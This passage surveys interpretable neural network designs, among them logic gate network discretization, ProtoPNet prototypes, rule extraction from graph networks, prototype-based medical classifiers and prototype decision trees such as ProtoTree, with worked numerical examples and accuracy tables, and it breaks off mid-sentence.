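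Fixing learned gates makes the logic exact, but the fixed network may be less accurate than the one training produced. Petersen and colleagues found a drop in accuracy of less than 0.1% on MNIST. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues found a drop of about 3% on CIFAR10, which grew with the number of layers. They reduced the gap by 98% by randomly sampling a single gate for each unit, according to the unit's gate probabilities, each time the network computed an output during training. *LILogic Net* (2025) reports a final drop of less than 0.1 percentage points without such sampling. As with NeuroLogic, the two networks can have similar accuracy and still disagree on individual examples.

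Fixing each gate to its most likely function can make a network's output wrong even when every gate is nearly certain. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves this with an example. A network whose correct output is 1 adds up 100 units, each with a probability of 99% for "always false" and 1% for "always true". Before fixing, the network correctly gives 100 × 0.01 = 1. After fixing, every unit is false and the sum is 0. In Gerlach's tests on CIFAR10, fixing all gates two-thirds of the way through training and then continuing to train gave 66.4% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for fixing them at the end.

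An exact formula can also be too long to read. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* cites a gate network that reaches 85% accuracy on CIFAR10 with just under 29 million gates. If each gate has two inputs, the full formula for one output after 12 layers can have 2¹² = 4,096 literals, and a class score counts many such outputs. The RRL lets users shorten the rules, at some loss of accuracy, by adding a penalty on the weights. Each LogicCBM gate has at most two concepts, but the score for a bird species is a weighted sum of 250 gate outputs.

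## Prototypes as conditions in a rule

The gates of a LogicCBM combine concepts that people have already named, whereas ProtoPNet (Chen et al., NeurIPS 2019) takes its parts from the training photographs. ProtoPNet does not produce rules, but several rule-based systems build on the way it compares images with these parts.

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) describes an earlier network that compared whole images of handwritten digits with 15 prototypes. It needed a decoder, a second network that turns vectors back into pictures, to show what the prototypes looked like. The decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when applied to natural photographs. ProtoPNet compares patches instead of whole images and needs no decoder.

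### From a photograph to a score

Chen and colleagues' network classifies a bird in four steps:

1. An image network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches and describes each patch by a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance d to all 49 patches and keeps the smallest.
3. It converts this distance into a similarity score.
4. For each species, it multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total wins.

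The conversion in the third step is

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where ε is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero. With ε at 0.0001, the scores are:

| Squared distance d | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.02 | 3.93 |
| 0.31 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.22 |

The clay-coloured sparrow's scores from earlier, 3.954 and 1.447, therefore correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

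### Training and projection

Training begins with the image network and the prototypes, which together minimise

classification loss + λ₁·Clst + λ₂·Sep

Clst is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a photograph and any prototype of its species, averaged over the training set. Sep is the negative of the same average for prototypes of all other species. If the distances above are the smallest of their kind, the sparrow photograph contributes 0.02 to Clst and −0.31 to Sep. Training lowers both terms, which pulls patches towards prototypes of their own species and pushes them away from the rest. During this stage, each prototype has a fixed weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other.

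At this point a prototype is only a list of numbers. The next stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, which gives it a source that people can look at. To display the prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 × 7 map of similarities to the size of that photograph and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values.

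Moving the prototypes could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the winning species leads by enough points. However, with ten prototypes per species, the theorem requires a lead of at least 20·log 2, or about 13.9 points, even if the prototypes hardly move. The sparrow's matching head added only about 4 points, so the theorem applies only to very confident predictions.

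The last stage adjusts only the final weights. A penalty pushes the weights for other species' prototypes towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it does not look like a woodpecker".

On cropped CUB photographs, six versions of ProtoPNet had accuracies between 76.1% and 80.2%, while ordinary networks with the same image layers had accuracies between 74.6% and 82.3%. ProtoPNet was more accurate than its counterpart in two of the six comparisons and at most 3.5 points less accurate in the others. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets together gave an accuracy of 84.8% but required three times as many prototypes.

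### Why the weighted sum is not a rule

Suppose a species has ten prototypes, each with a weight of 1, and one of them shows a yellow forehead. Two photographs produce these invented scores:

| | Forehead | Each of the other nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 4.0 | 1.0 | 13.0 |
| Photograph B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 13.7 |

Photograph B gets the higher total although nothing in it resembles the forehead. Its other nine matches are all poor, about as close as the head of the Brewer's sparrow was to the clay-coloured sparrow, but together they more than make up for the missing forehead. This happens easily because the similarity stays above zero at any distance, so every prototype adds to the total. A rule that requires the forehead would reject photograph B regardless of its other scores.

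The number of prototypes is also a problem, since ten for each of 200 species makes 2,000. In *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) point out that a fixed number per class produces many redundant prototypes, because some parts distinguish groups of classes rather than single classes. Later networks share prototypes between classes or remove duplicates, but nobody has a method for finding the best number.

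### Turning a similarity into a condition

The simplest way to get a condition is to set a threshold. With a threshold of 3, which corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.05, the clay-coloured head is present in the sparrow photograph and the Brewer's head is absent. A rule can then use both:

clay-coloured sparrow ← clay-coloured head ∧ ¬Brewer's head

Geng and colleagues' search for the threshold that best separates a class from the rest could supply the cut-off.

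A fuzzy condition keeps the degree of similarity but needs it on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing by the highest possible score does not work well, because that maximum depends on the arbitrary ε. For practically the same distance, the score of 3.954 becomes 0.43 when ε is 0.0001 and 0.29 when ε is 0.000001. The function exp(−d) does not depend on ε and gives 0.98 for the clay-coloured head and 0.73 for the Brewer's head. The choice of scale can decide whether a rule is true. With exp(−d), both heads pass a cut-off of 0.5, so the rule above rejects the sparrow.

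Other systems count a condition as true when its prototype is the one nearest to the input. This needs no threshold, but some prototype is always nearest, so one condition is true even for an input that resembles none of the prototypes.

*Towards Deep Machine Reasoning* (2020) writes one rule per prototype: "if the input is similar to this prototype, it belongs to this class". It treats "similar to" as a degree of truth and joins the rules for a class with OR. With Gödel's OR, the class takes the value of its closest prototype, so weak matches no longer add up. But a rule with one condition can't require both a yellow forehead and a black body. ProtoTree combines several comparisons by placing them at the nodes of a decision tree, and the four systems below combine them in other ways.

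### Prototypes of explanations for graph networks

A graph neural network classifies graphs, such as molecules, by passing information along their edges. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, extract rules from such a network after someone has trained it. Their system, GLGExplainer, works as follows:

1. An existing tool marks the edges that mattered most for each prediction, and a cut-off splits them into separate pieces.
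2. A second graph network turns each piece into a vector of ten numbers.
3. The system compares this vector with every prototype, using ProtoPNet's similarity formula, and assigns the piece to the most similar one.
4. A prototype counts as true for a graph if at least one piece of that graph belongs to it.
5. An entropy-layer network learns to reproduce the original network's predictions from these true-or-false values, and its truth table yields the formula.

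One test used 1,000 artificial graphs, some with small patterns of nodes attached in the shape of a house, a grid or a wheel. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of the three shapes. With six prototypes, the entropy-layer network agreed with the original network on 96% of test graphs. The only mistake in its formula was putting graphs with all three shapes in class 1. The original network had made the same mistake on every such graph in its training data, so the formula revealed a real fault in that network.

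The Mutagenicity molecules needed only two prototypes. One represented the nitro group, NO₂, and the other represented everything else, so the formula amounts to this:

mutagenic ↔ NO₂

Agreement with the original network was lower here, at 81%. Molecules with three or more fused rings also tend to cause mutations, but the formula has no condition for them. In a third test, the network classified people as doctors or nurses from their recorded contacts in a hospital ward, and agreement was 85%.

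Assigning each piece to a single prototype was essential for faithful formulas. When Azzolin and colleagues let pieces belong partly to several prototypes, the entropy-layer network still imitated the original well, but the formulas were less than half as faithful. The network had learned to use the exact degrees of similarity, which are lost to rounding in the truth table.

Azzolin and colleagues named each prototype after looking at typical pieces for it. In the artificial graphs, one prototype covered all pieces with at least two shapes, and they rewrote it as a conjunction of those shapes to make the formula readable.

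### Prototypes in a logic program

*Declarative Design of Neural Predicates in Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (Hinnerichs, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2024) starts from rules that a person has written. It uses DeepProbLog, a programming language in which a neural network supplies the probabilities of some facts. Under one rule, two images add up to S if the first shows the digit X, the second shows Y, and X + Y = S. The condition "this image shows a 3" is a neural predicate, meaning that a network computes its probability.

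In this version, each digit has a prototype with a mean and a spread. An encoder turns the image into a vector, and the program computes how likely each prototype is to produce that vector. Dividing each likelihood by the total gives the digit's probability. If the likelihoods are 6 for the digit 3, 3 for the digit 5, 1 for the digit 8 and negligible for the rest, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a picture of a letter would also count as some digit.

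The program then applies the rule exactly. Suppose the first image is a 3 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1, and the second is a 4 with probability 0.8 and a 9 with probability 0.2. The sum is 7 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It is 12 with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, since both 3 + 9 and 8 + 4 give 12. It is 17 with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

The prototypes reduced accuracy only slightly. The program recognised 98.4% of single digits, compared with 98.7% for the usual DeepProbLog. When the training data gave only the sums, it got 94.2% of the sums right, compared with 95.6%. However, each training step took twice as long.

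The program can also apply its rules in reverse. To produce two images whose digits add up to 7, it chooses suitable digits, draws a random vector from each digit's cloud and decodes it into a picture. Hinnerichs and colleagues judged each picture by the label of the most similar training image. The answers were right in 88.1% of cases for single digits, 81.5% for sums, and 62.2% for sums of four-digit numbers with four of the images missing. In the simpler tasks, the program always chose a correct prototype, and the errors came from blurred pictures that looked more like another digit.

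### Prototype parts of patient records

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, present MEDIC, a network that uses small groups of test results in place of image patches. MEDIC first sorts each measurement into three ranges and learns the boundaries during training. It starts with soft boundaries, so a value can belong partly to two ranges, and later makes them sharp. Learned masks then select groups of ranges and yes-or-no features, called parts. A small network turns each part into a vector, and MEDIC compares these vectors with its prototypes. As in ProtoPNet, training ends by replacing each prototype with the nearest part of a real record.

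This gives each prototype a description in words. One of those for cirrhosis, a liver disease, is

bilirubin from 0.79 to 3.43 ∧ no enlarged liver ∧ no spider veins

Some of the learned boundaries are close to clinical ones. For example, the lower boundary for albumin is 3.70, and the usual lower limit is 3.5. For copper, the first range ends at −8.98, an impossible value, so the network effectively uses two ranges.

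The table shows the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is low for any model that neglects the rarer outcome.

| Model | Cirrhosis | Kidney disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.656 | 0.989 | 0.733 |
| Random forest | 0.674 | 1.000 | 0.743 |
| XGBoost | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.745 |
| Ordinary network | 0.677 | 1.000 | 0.738 |
| MEDIC | 0.689 | 1.000 | 0.737 |

The differences are small, and the kidney dataset has only 158 patients and is too easy to distinguish between the models. MEDIC also uses few prototypes (14 for cirrhosis), although two of these have identical descriptions.

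The prototypes look like rules, but MEDIC does not use them as rules. Karolczak and Stefanowski present a patient for whom the network predicted death. The second most similar prototype, with a similarity of 0.846, is

no enlarged liver ∧ no spider veins ∧ cholesterol of at least 667 ∧ copper of at least 103.76

The patient has an enlarged liver, a cholesterol level of 370 and a copper level of 42, so three of the four conditions are false. None of the 14 conjunctions is true for this patient. Twelve require a liver of normal size, one requires bilirubin below 0.79 when the patient's is 0.8, and one requires much more albumin than the patient has. The network compares vectors and adds up weighted results, as ProtoPNet does. The conjunction only describes the record from which the prototype came. Karolczak and Stefanowski list "no enlarged liver" among the signals that contributed, but a doctor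 who took it as a reason for the prediction would be misled.

### Fuzzy rules for endoscopy images

Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, build rules on a foundation model, a large network that others trained on millions of images, and leave it unchanged. The network divides each image of the digestive tract into 196 patches, and a clustering method picks typical patches of normal and abnormal tissue as prototypes.

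To compute the similarity between a patch and a prototype, the system divides the distance between them by the sum of the patch's distances to all prototypes, then subtracts the result from 1. Distances of 1, 3 and 6 give similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Doubling all three distances would give the same similarities, so a patch unlike any known tissue can still count as highly similar to a prototype. After rescaling, the system translates each similarity into "low", "medium" or "high" with triangular membership functions. If the three triangles are centred at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and each falls to zero at the next centre, a similarity of 0.7 is "high" to degree 0.67 and "medium" to degree 0.33.

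For one patch, the system produced this rule:

IF similarity to abnormal prototype 6 is high AND similarity to normal prototype 1 is low THEN abnormal (certainty 0.4701)

For one dataset, the full set has 35 rules, each with at most six conditions. An image counts as abnormal if at least half of its patches do. The table compares the rules with a linear classifier on the same features, after pretraining on endoscopy images (GastroNet) or everyday photographs (ImageNet). The first two rows give AUC, and the last gives the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true polyp areas.

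| Task | GastroNet, rules | GastroNet, linear | ImageNet, rules | ImageNet, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule endoscopy | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary endoscopy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Polyp outlines | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Increasing the number of prototypes from five to fifteen per class raised the AUC for capsule endoscopy from 0.778 to 0.847. The rules stayed the same length because the printed rules include only the strongest conditions, while the decision uses all the prototypes. The system multiplies each similarity by its degree of membership in the best-fitting term, averages the results for each class, and picks the class with the higher average. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis report that scoring the rules reproduces the classifier's decisions exactly, but the scoring uses these same averages, so two patches could match the same printed conditions and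 still get different answers.

The multiplication also means that a closer match to abnormal tissue can count as weaker evidence of disease. With the triangles above, a similarity of 0.5 is fully "medium" and contributes 0.5, while a similarity of 0.6 is "medium" to degree 0.67 and contributes only 0.4.

### A picture in place of a name

Prototypes don't require labelled concepts, although Chen and colleagues did crop the photographs with the bounding boxes that come with CUB. However, the viewer has to interpret what each prototype means. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prototype that shows part of a white pelican. The network may be responding to the white neck, the orange colour of the beak or the shape of the beak. Each reading gives a different rule, and the rules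 disagree about a white-necked bird with a black beak. Nauta and colleagues try to identify which feature matters by changing the colour or shape in an image and measuring how far its similarity to the prototype falls.

A prototype may represent background instead of the bird. Chen and colleagues found that this is usually so when the nearest training patches come from several species, and they remove such prototypes. In the endoscopy system, every patch of an abnormal image counts as abnormal during training, including patches of healthy tissue. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis acknowledge that this may bias the abnormal prototypes towards the surroundings of a lesion.

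Showing several matching patches for each prototype narrows down what the prototype could represent, but Elhadri and colleagues note that the viewer still has to infer what the patches have in common. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of medical imaging, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing inputs with prototypes does not by itself make a model more interpretable than a linear classifier. Of the 101 papers they studied most closely, 26 explain predictions through parts or cases, and only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful to the model.

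Prototype conditions are especially hard to read when they are negated. A birder who reads "¬yellow forehead" knows exactly what to check. A crossed-out picture of a forehead means that no patch came close enough to it, but the mismatch could come from the bird's colour, its feathers or the angle of its head. When a prototype does match, the viewer can at least compare the two patches to see what they share.

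## Prototype comparisons as routing functions in decision trees

A decision tree can combine several prototype comparisons into one rule. Each internal node holds a prototype. An input goes one way if it contains a close match and the other way if not, and the leaf it reaches gives the class. The path to that leaf is a conjunction of conditions such as "red chest present" and "black eye stripe absent". ProtoTree, a network built this way, needs about 200 prototypes for the 200 bird species in CUB, while ProtoPNet uses 2,000.

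### Soft and hard trees

In a hard tree, each node sends the whole input to one child, so the input reaches exactly one leaf. Ji and colleagues point out that such trees do not fit the gradient-based training of neural networks. As in the RRL's rounded network, a small change to the parameters usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

A soft tree sends each input to both children, with weights that add up to 1. The function that sets these weights is the node's routing function. A leaf's weight π is the product of the branch weights on the path from the root, and the tree's output is a weighted sum over all leaves:

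f(x) = Σ_ℓ π_ℓ(x) · q_ℓ

In a classifier, q_ℓ is usually a fixed list of class probabilities stored at leaf ℓ. Cinquin, Rukat and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Boosted Soft Trees*, trace this design to a 2012 paper. All the weights change smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust every node at once.

Hehn, Kooij and Hamprecht (2019) explain in *End-to-End Learning of Decision Trees and Forests* that a soft tree has to compute every path at prediction time, while a reasonably balanced hard tree visits only a few nodes per input, a number that grows with the logarithm of the tree's size. A soft tree is also harder to interpret, because every node contributes to its answer and no single path fully explains it.

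### Linear splits and node vectors

Most soft trees use a linear split. Kontschieder, Fiterau and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Decision Forests*, let a deep network produce one raw score per node and turned each score into a branch weight with the sigmoid function. (They use the term "routing function" for the probability of reaching a leaf.) Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, applied the split directly to the input:

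weight of the right branch = σ(β(w·x + b))

β controls how sharp the decision is. If the input x is an image, the weight vector w has one entry per pixel, so a person can view w as an image too. In a tree for handwritten digits, one node near the bottom only had to separate 3s from 8s, and its weights responded to the two areas where extra ink turns a 3 into an 8.

Frosst and Hinton trained a tree of depth eight on MNIST pixels. It was 94.45% accurate, compared with 99.21% for a convolutional network, and reached 96.76% when trained on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions. They took the output from the leaf with the greatest weight. Averaging over all leaves was marginally more accurate, but the explanation would then have involved every node.

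Linear splits can also get stuck during training, because a node that sends almost every input to one side has a gradient close to zero. Frosst and Hinton therefore penalised nodes that split their inputs unequally. They halved the penalty at each deeper level, because an uneven split may be appropriate near the bottom of the tree, where a node separates only a few classes.

Splitting on the hidden features of a deep network is more accurate than splitting on pixels, but the weights can no longer be viewed as an image. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trains a soft tree, converts it into a hard one and prunes it. It cautions that readers still need a separate method to interpret hidden features.

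*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap et al., 2020) derives the splits from an already trained network, whose last layer has a weight vector for each class. The Neural-Backed Decision Tree uses these vectors as leaves, repeatedly pairs the most similar ones to build a tree, and gives each internal node the average of the vectors below it. At every node, a softmax over the inner products of the input with the children's vectors sets the branch weights.

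Suppose the class vectors are (3, 1) for "cat", (3, −1) for "dog" and (−1, 2) for "plane". Cats and dogs share a node with the vector (3, 0). For an input (0.5, 0.2), the inner products at the root are 1.5 for this node and −0.1 for "plane", so the softmax gives the cat–dog node a probability of 0.83. At that node, the inner products are 1.7 for "cat" and 1.3 for "dog", so "cat" gets 0.60 of that probability. The final probabilities are about 0.50 for "cat", 0.33 for "dog" and 0.17 for "plane". With two children, the softmax depends only on the difference between their inner products, so each split is still linear.

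The tree works well only after further training with a loss on the path products. On CIFAR100, this raised its accuracy from 61.93% to 77.09%, slightly above the original network's 75.92%. On ImageNet, the tree's accuracy was 76.60%, compared with 77.23% for the original network.

The node names come from WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. A node that leads to "cat" and "dog" is named after their closest common category, "mammal". The name describes the classes below the node, but the node splits them by comparing hidden vectors, which people cannot interpret directly. It may therefore respond to something other than the named category. Wan and colleagues give the example of pencils and wires, which look alike because both are cylindrical, an attribute that WordNet's hierarchy of objects does not cover.

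### Distance to a prototype

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) describes ProtoTree, a decision tree with one prototype at each internal node. As in ProtoPNet, the network finds the patch of the photograph closest to each prototype, and people can see the patches it compares.

The distance d to that patch can't serve as a branch weight. It can exceed 1, and it is smallest when the match is best. ProtoTree therefore uses

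- weight of the right branch = exp(−d)
- weight of the left branch = 1 − exp(−d)

An input that matches the prototype perfectly has a distance of 0 and goes entirely to the right. The two weights are equal when exp(−d) = 0.5, at d = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. An input goes mostly to the right below this distance and mostly to the left above it. Here d is the unsquared distance, whereas ProtoPNet's score uses the squared distance. A ProtoTree node has no equivalent of the term b that shifts a linear split's boundary, so the image network has to learn features for which 0.69 is a useful cut-off at every node.

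In one example, a tree of depth two has three prototypes and four leaves. For one photograph, the distance to the prototype is 0.2 at the root, 1.0 at the right child and 0.5 at the left child. The right branches from these nodes get weights of 0.82, 0.37 and 0.61, respectively.

| Root prototype | Next prototype | Calculation | Leaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.82 × 0.37 | 0.30 |
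| present | absent | 0.82 × 0.63 | 0.52 |
| absent | present | 0.18 × 0.61 | 0.11 |
| absent | absent | 0.18 × 0.39 | 0.07 |

If these leaves give "scarlet tanager" probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, the tree's output for that species is 0.03 + 0.47 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.52.

### Training a ProtoTree

Nauta and colleagues train the network as follows:

1. Choose a height h and build a full tree with 2^h leaves and 2^h − 1 prototypes. Every leaf starts with equal probabilities for all classes.
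2. Take a pretrained image network and keep most of it fixed for 30 passes through the data while backpropagation adjusts the prototypes. Then train the image network and the prototypes together.
3. After each batch of photographs, update the leaves with a separate formula.
4. When training ends, prune the leaves that learned nothing.
5. Replace each remaining prototype with the closest patch from a training photograph.

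The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy between the predicted and true classes. ProtoTree does not need ProtoPNet's extra loss terms because its prototypes do not belong to any class.

**The leaf update.** Backpropagation could also train the leaves, but Nauta and colleagues found that this made the tree less accurate. They adapted a formula from Kontschieder and colleagues, in which each leaf receives credit for its part in predicting the true class y of a photograph:

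credit of leaf ℓ = π_ℓ(x) · q_ℓ(y) / f_y(x)

where f_y(x) is the probability that the whole tree gives to y. Suppose a leaf receives 0.4 of a blackbird photograph and gives "blackbird" a probability of 0.5, while the tree as a whole gives it 0.25. The leaf's credit is 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 0.8, and the other leaves share the remaining 0.2. Each leaf adds up its credits by species, and the totals determine its new probabilities.

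Kontschieder and colleagues divide each total by the sum of all totals. They prove that, with the routing held fixed, every such update lowers the loss until the leaves stop changing. ProtoTree puts the totals through a softmax, which exaggerates differences. For totals of 20 and 10, division gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, while the softmax gives the first more than 0.9999. The softmax also gives all species equal probabilities in a leaf with no credit. These two effects probably help explain why almost every leaf in a trained ProtoTree either settles on one species or stays nearly uniform.

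Kontschieder and colleagues update the leaves in a separate pass through the data. ProtoTree instead updates them with each batch, reusing predictions it has already computed, which roughly halves the training time.

Nauta and colleagues prune the tree by removing every leaf whose highest probability is at most 0.01. For comparison, a uniform leaf over 200 species gives each a probability of 0.005. If pruning removes a whole branch, the parent node is removed too, because it no longer has two branches to route between. On CUB, a tree of height nine shrank from 511 prototypes to about 202, and its accuracy changed from 82.21% to 82.19%. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 types of car, a tree of height eleven shrank from 2,047 prototypes to about 195.

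The tree needs at least as many leaves as classes. At height seven, it had only 128 leaves for 200 bird species, and its accuracy was 41.8%. Accuracy rose to 81.0% at height eight, and greater heights added little more than one percentage point.

A binary tree has one more leaf than it has internal nodes, so a tree with 202 prototypes has 203 leaves. If every species keeps a leaf, nearly all of them have only one, and therefore only one path and one conjunction. The blackbird rule used earlier had two conjunctions joined with OR, one for males and one for females. If blackbirds have only one leaf, their conjunction must consist of conditions that both the black male and the brown female satisfy, or the tree will misclassify one of them.

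Replacing ProtoTree's trained prototypes with real image patches hardly affected accuracy, because the prototypes were already very close to those patches, at an average distance of about 0.002 on CUB. ProtoPNet has to repeat this step during training, but ProtoTree needs it only once, at the end. Nauta and colleagues also required each patch to come from a species that appears somewhere below the node, so a node that separates white-bellied birds shows the belly of one of those birds. This restriction had no noticeable effect on accuracy.

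### From a soft tree to a hard one

Nauta and colleagues tested two ways of reducing a trained soft tree to one path per photograph. The greedy method starts at the root and goes right whenever exp(−d) is above 0.5. The other computes the weights of all the leaves and picks the one with the largest weight.

The two can give different results. Suppose the distances in the small tree are 0.6 at the root, 0.69 at the right child and 0.05 at the left child, so that the right branches have weights of 0.549, 0.502 and 0.951, respectively.

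| Root prototype | Next prototype | Leaf weight |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.275 |
| present | absent | 0.273 |
| absent | present | 0.429 |
| absent | absent | 0.022 |

The greedy method takes the right branch twice, both times by a narrow margin, and reaches a leaf with a weight of 0.275. The heaviest leaf is on the left side of the root and has a weight of 0.429 because the match at the left child is nearly perfect. Wan and colleagues use soft trees so that a near tie at the root does not have to determine the answer.

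Such conflicts are rare in trained ProtoTrees. The table shows each method's accuracy and its fidelity, the share of test photographs that the method assigns to the same class as the soft tree.

| Method | CUB accuracy | CUB fidelity | Cars accuracy | Cars fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 82.20% | – | 86.58% | – |
| Heaviest leaf | 82.19% | 0.999 | 86.58% | 1.000 |
| Greedy path | 82.07% | 0.987 | 86.43% | 0.992 |

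Picking the heaviest leaf is slightly more accurate, but only the greedy method ensures that every condition on the path is true. In the example, the path to the heaviest leaf lists the root prototype as absent, which is false because its distance of 0.6 is below the cut-off. On CUB, the two methods can predict different species for at most 1.4% of the photographs, so the greedy method gives an exact rule with little loss of accuracy.

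### Reading a path as a rule

One path in a ProtoTree for birds becomes this rule:

red chest ∧ black wing ∧ ¬black stripe near the eye → scarlet tanager

In a greedy tree, the network computes its answer by checking these conditions, so the rule always matches the prediction. A person chose the rule's wording after looking at the patches, but the network only checks whether some patch lies within 0.69 of a stored vector.

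The whole tree is a list of about 203 such rules. Exactly one of them is true for any photograph, so readers don't have to weigh rules against each other, unlike with the RRL. On CUB, the rules have 3 to 9 conditions, 8.3 on average. Species can also share conditions. The mallard and the ruby-throated hummingbird, for example, share a green prototype but have little else in common.

ProtoPNet's explanation is longer because every prototype adds to some species' score. Nauta and colleagues count all 2,000 as part of a single prediction. That count is right for explaining why one species outscored the other 199, but the winning species' ten prototypes are enough to explain its own score.

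### Accuracy on birds and cars

The table compares single networks and groups of networks whose predictions are combined.

| Model | CUB accuracy | CUB prototypes | Cars accuracy | Cars prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 86.1% | 1,960 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 202 | 86.6% | 195 |
| Three ProtoPNets | 84.8% | 6,000 | 91.4% | 5,880 |
| Three ProtoTrees | 86.6% | 605 | 90.3% | 586 |
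| Five ProtoTrees | 87.2% | 1,008 | 91.5% | 977 |

ProtoTree clearly uses fewer prototypes, but the difference in accuracy is hard to attribute to the tree. ProtoTree used ResNet50 as its image network, while the ProtoPNet in this comparison used the smaller ResNet34. For birds, Nauta and colleagues also started from a network pretrained on iNaturalist, whose plant and animal photographs should be better preparation than ImageNet's everyday objects. For cars they used ImageNet pretraining, and ProtoTree's lead was only half a point, compared with 3 points on birds. Three ProtoTrees did worse on cars than three ProtoPNets. ProtoTree did have one disadvantage, because its test photographs were uncropped, whereas Chen and colleagues cropped theirs to the bird.

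Opaque networks at the same image size reached 85.8% to 87.5% on CUB. Five ProtoTrees matched them, but a reader has to follow five paths with up to 45 conditions in total. On cars, the opaque networks were about 2 points ahead of five ProtoTrees.

ProtoTree's 82.2% on CUB dates from 2021 and should not be taken as the current limit for prototype models. Later designs use stronger image networks, and some no longer train them along with the prototypes. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis note that joint training makes it impossible to tell whether good results come from the prototypes or from a well-adapted image network, and the comparison above has the same problem. Other work has moved away from trees. *ProtoSolo* (2025), for example, activates a single prototype per class so that readers do not have to combine several. But researchers still use small prototype trees where there are few classes.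 *An interpretable framework using foundation models for fish sex identification* (2026) describes a three-layer tree that sorts delta smelt by sex and labels each prototype on the path "Present" or "Absent".

### Absent parts, green leaves and sky

Half the branches in a ProtoTree stand for absences, which are harder to interpret than matches. In every such tree, exactly one leaf lies at the end of a path that always goes left. The rule for the species at that leaf consists entirely of negations:

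¬prototype 1 ∧ ¬prototype 2 ∧ … ∧ ¬prototype 8 → this species

Like the albatross rule from the ReLU network, this one works only by excluding the other species in the dataset. It also accepts any picture that resembles none of the prototypes. Distances in the CUB tree can reach 16, because each patch has 256 numbers between 0 and 1. If a photograph of a chair had a distance of 5 at all eight nodes, the leaf would get about 95% of the weight, and the tree would confidently classify the chair as that species. The ordinary cross-entropy loss does not discourage this.

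Some prototypes show the background. One node separates the grey catbird from the black tern by checking for a green leaf. It classifies the bird as a catbird if the leaf is present and as a tern otherwise, since the terns in the training photographs are usually surrounded by sky or water. A catbird photographed against the sky would therefore be classified as a tern if it reached this node. The path to the white-breasted nuthatch includes a patch of sky among its conditions, along with a white chest and a blue-grey wing.

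Nauta and colleagues argue that such prototypes reveal biases the network has learned. This is an advantage over an ordinary network, which could use the same leaf without anyone noticing. They suggest that a person might replace an unwanted prototype with a better patch, but they did not test this. Prototypes also reveal a bias only if the viewer recognises what they respond to. In a photograph of a tree swallow, one prototype matched either the bird's white chest or a curved branch, and a viewer cannot tell which from the pictures alone.

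Prototypes near the root are often the hardest to interpret. At the root, a single patch has to divide 200 bird species into two groups, and few visible parts do that neatly. Prototypes further down separate a handful of similar species and tend to show something recognisable, such as the long bill of Anna's hummingbird. This is a drawback because the root's condition is part of every rule in the tree, while a condition just above the leaves is part of only two. Nauta and colleagues propose nodes with several prototypes and more than two branches as a possible remedy.

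### Prototype trees on top of transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to let each patch take in information from the others. People often display the attention values as an explanation, but these only show which patches mattered. *ViT-NeT* (Kim, Ko and Nam, 2022) instead feeds the transformer's patches into a neural tree that makes the final classification. Kim and colleagues report that the combination was more accurate than other leading methods on standard benchmarks for telling similar species or products apart. A journal version is titled *Neural Tree Decoder for Interpretation of Vision Transformers*. The similarly named *ViTree* (2024) is a different model that follows a single path through its tree.

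*ProtoPFormer* (2022) criticizes ViT-NeT for using the transformer merely to extract features and for adding many parameters with its tree. A plain prototype tree adds very few parameters; in a ProtoTree of height eight, the prototypes and leaves account for about 0.5% of the 24 million total.

Attention also makes prototypes harder to interpret. A patch in a transformer contains information from the whole image, so a match with a "red chest" patch may partly depend on the head or the background.

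Du, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *ST-Tree with Interpretability for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, apply the same idea to recordings from several sensors, such as heart signals or the movements of a hand. A transformer divides each recording into stretches of time, and a tree with three layers compares these with its prototypes. The routing function is

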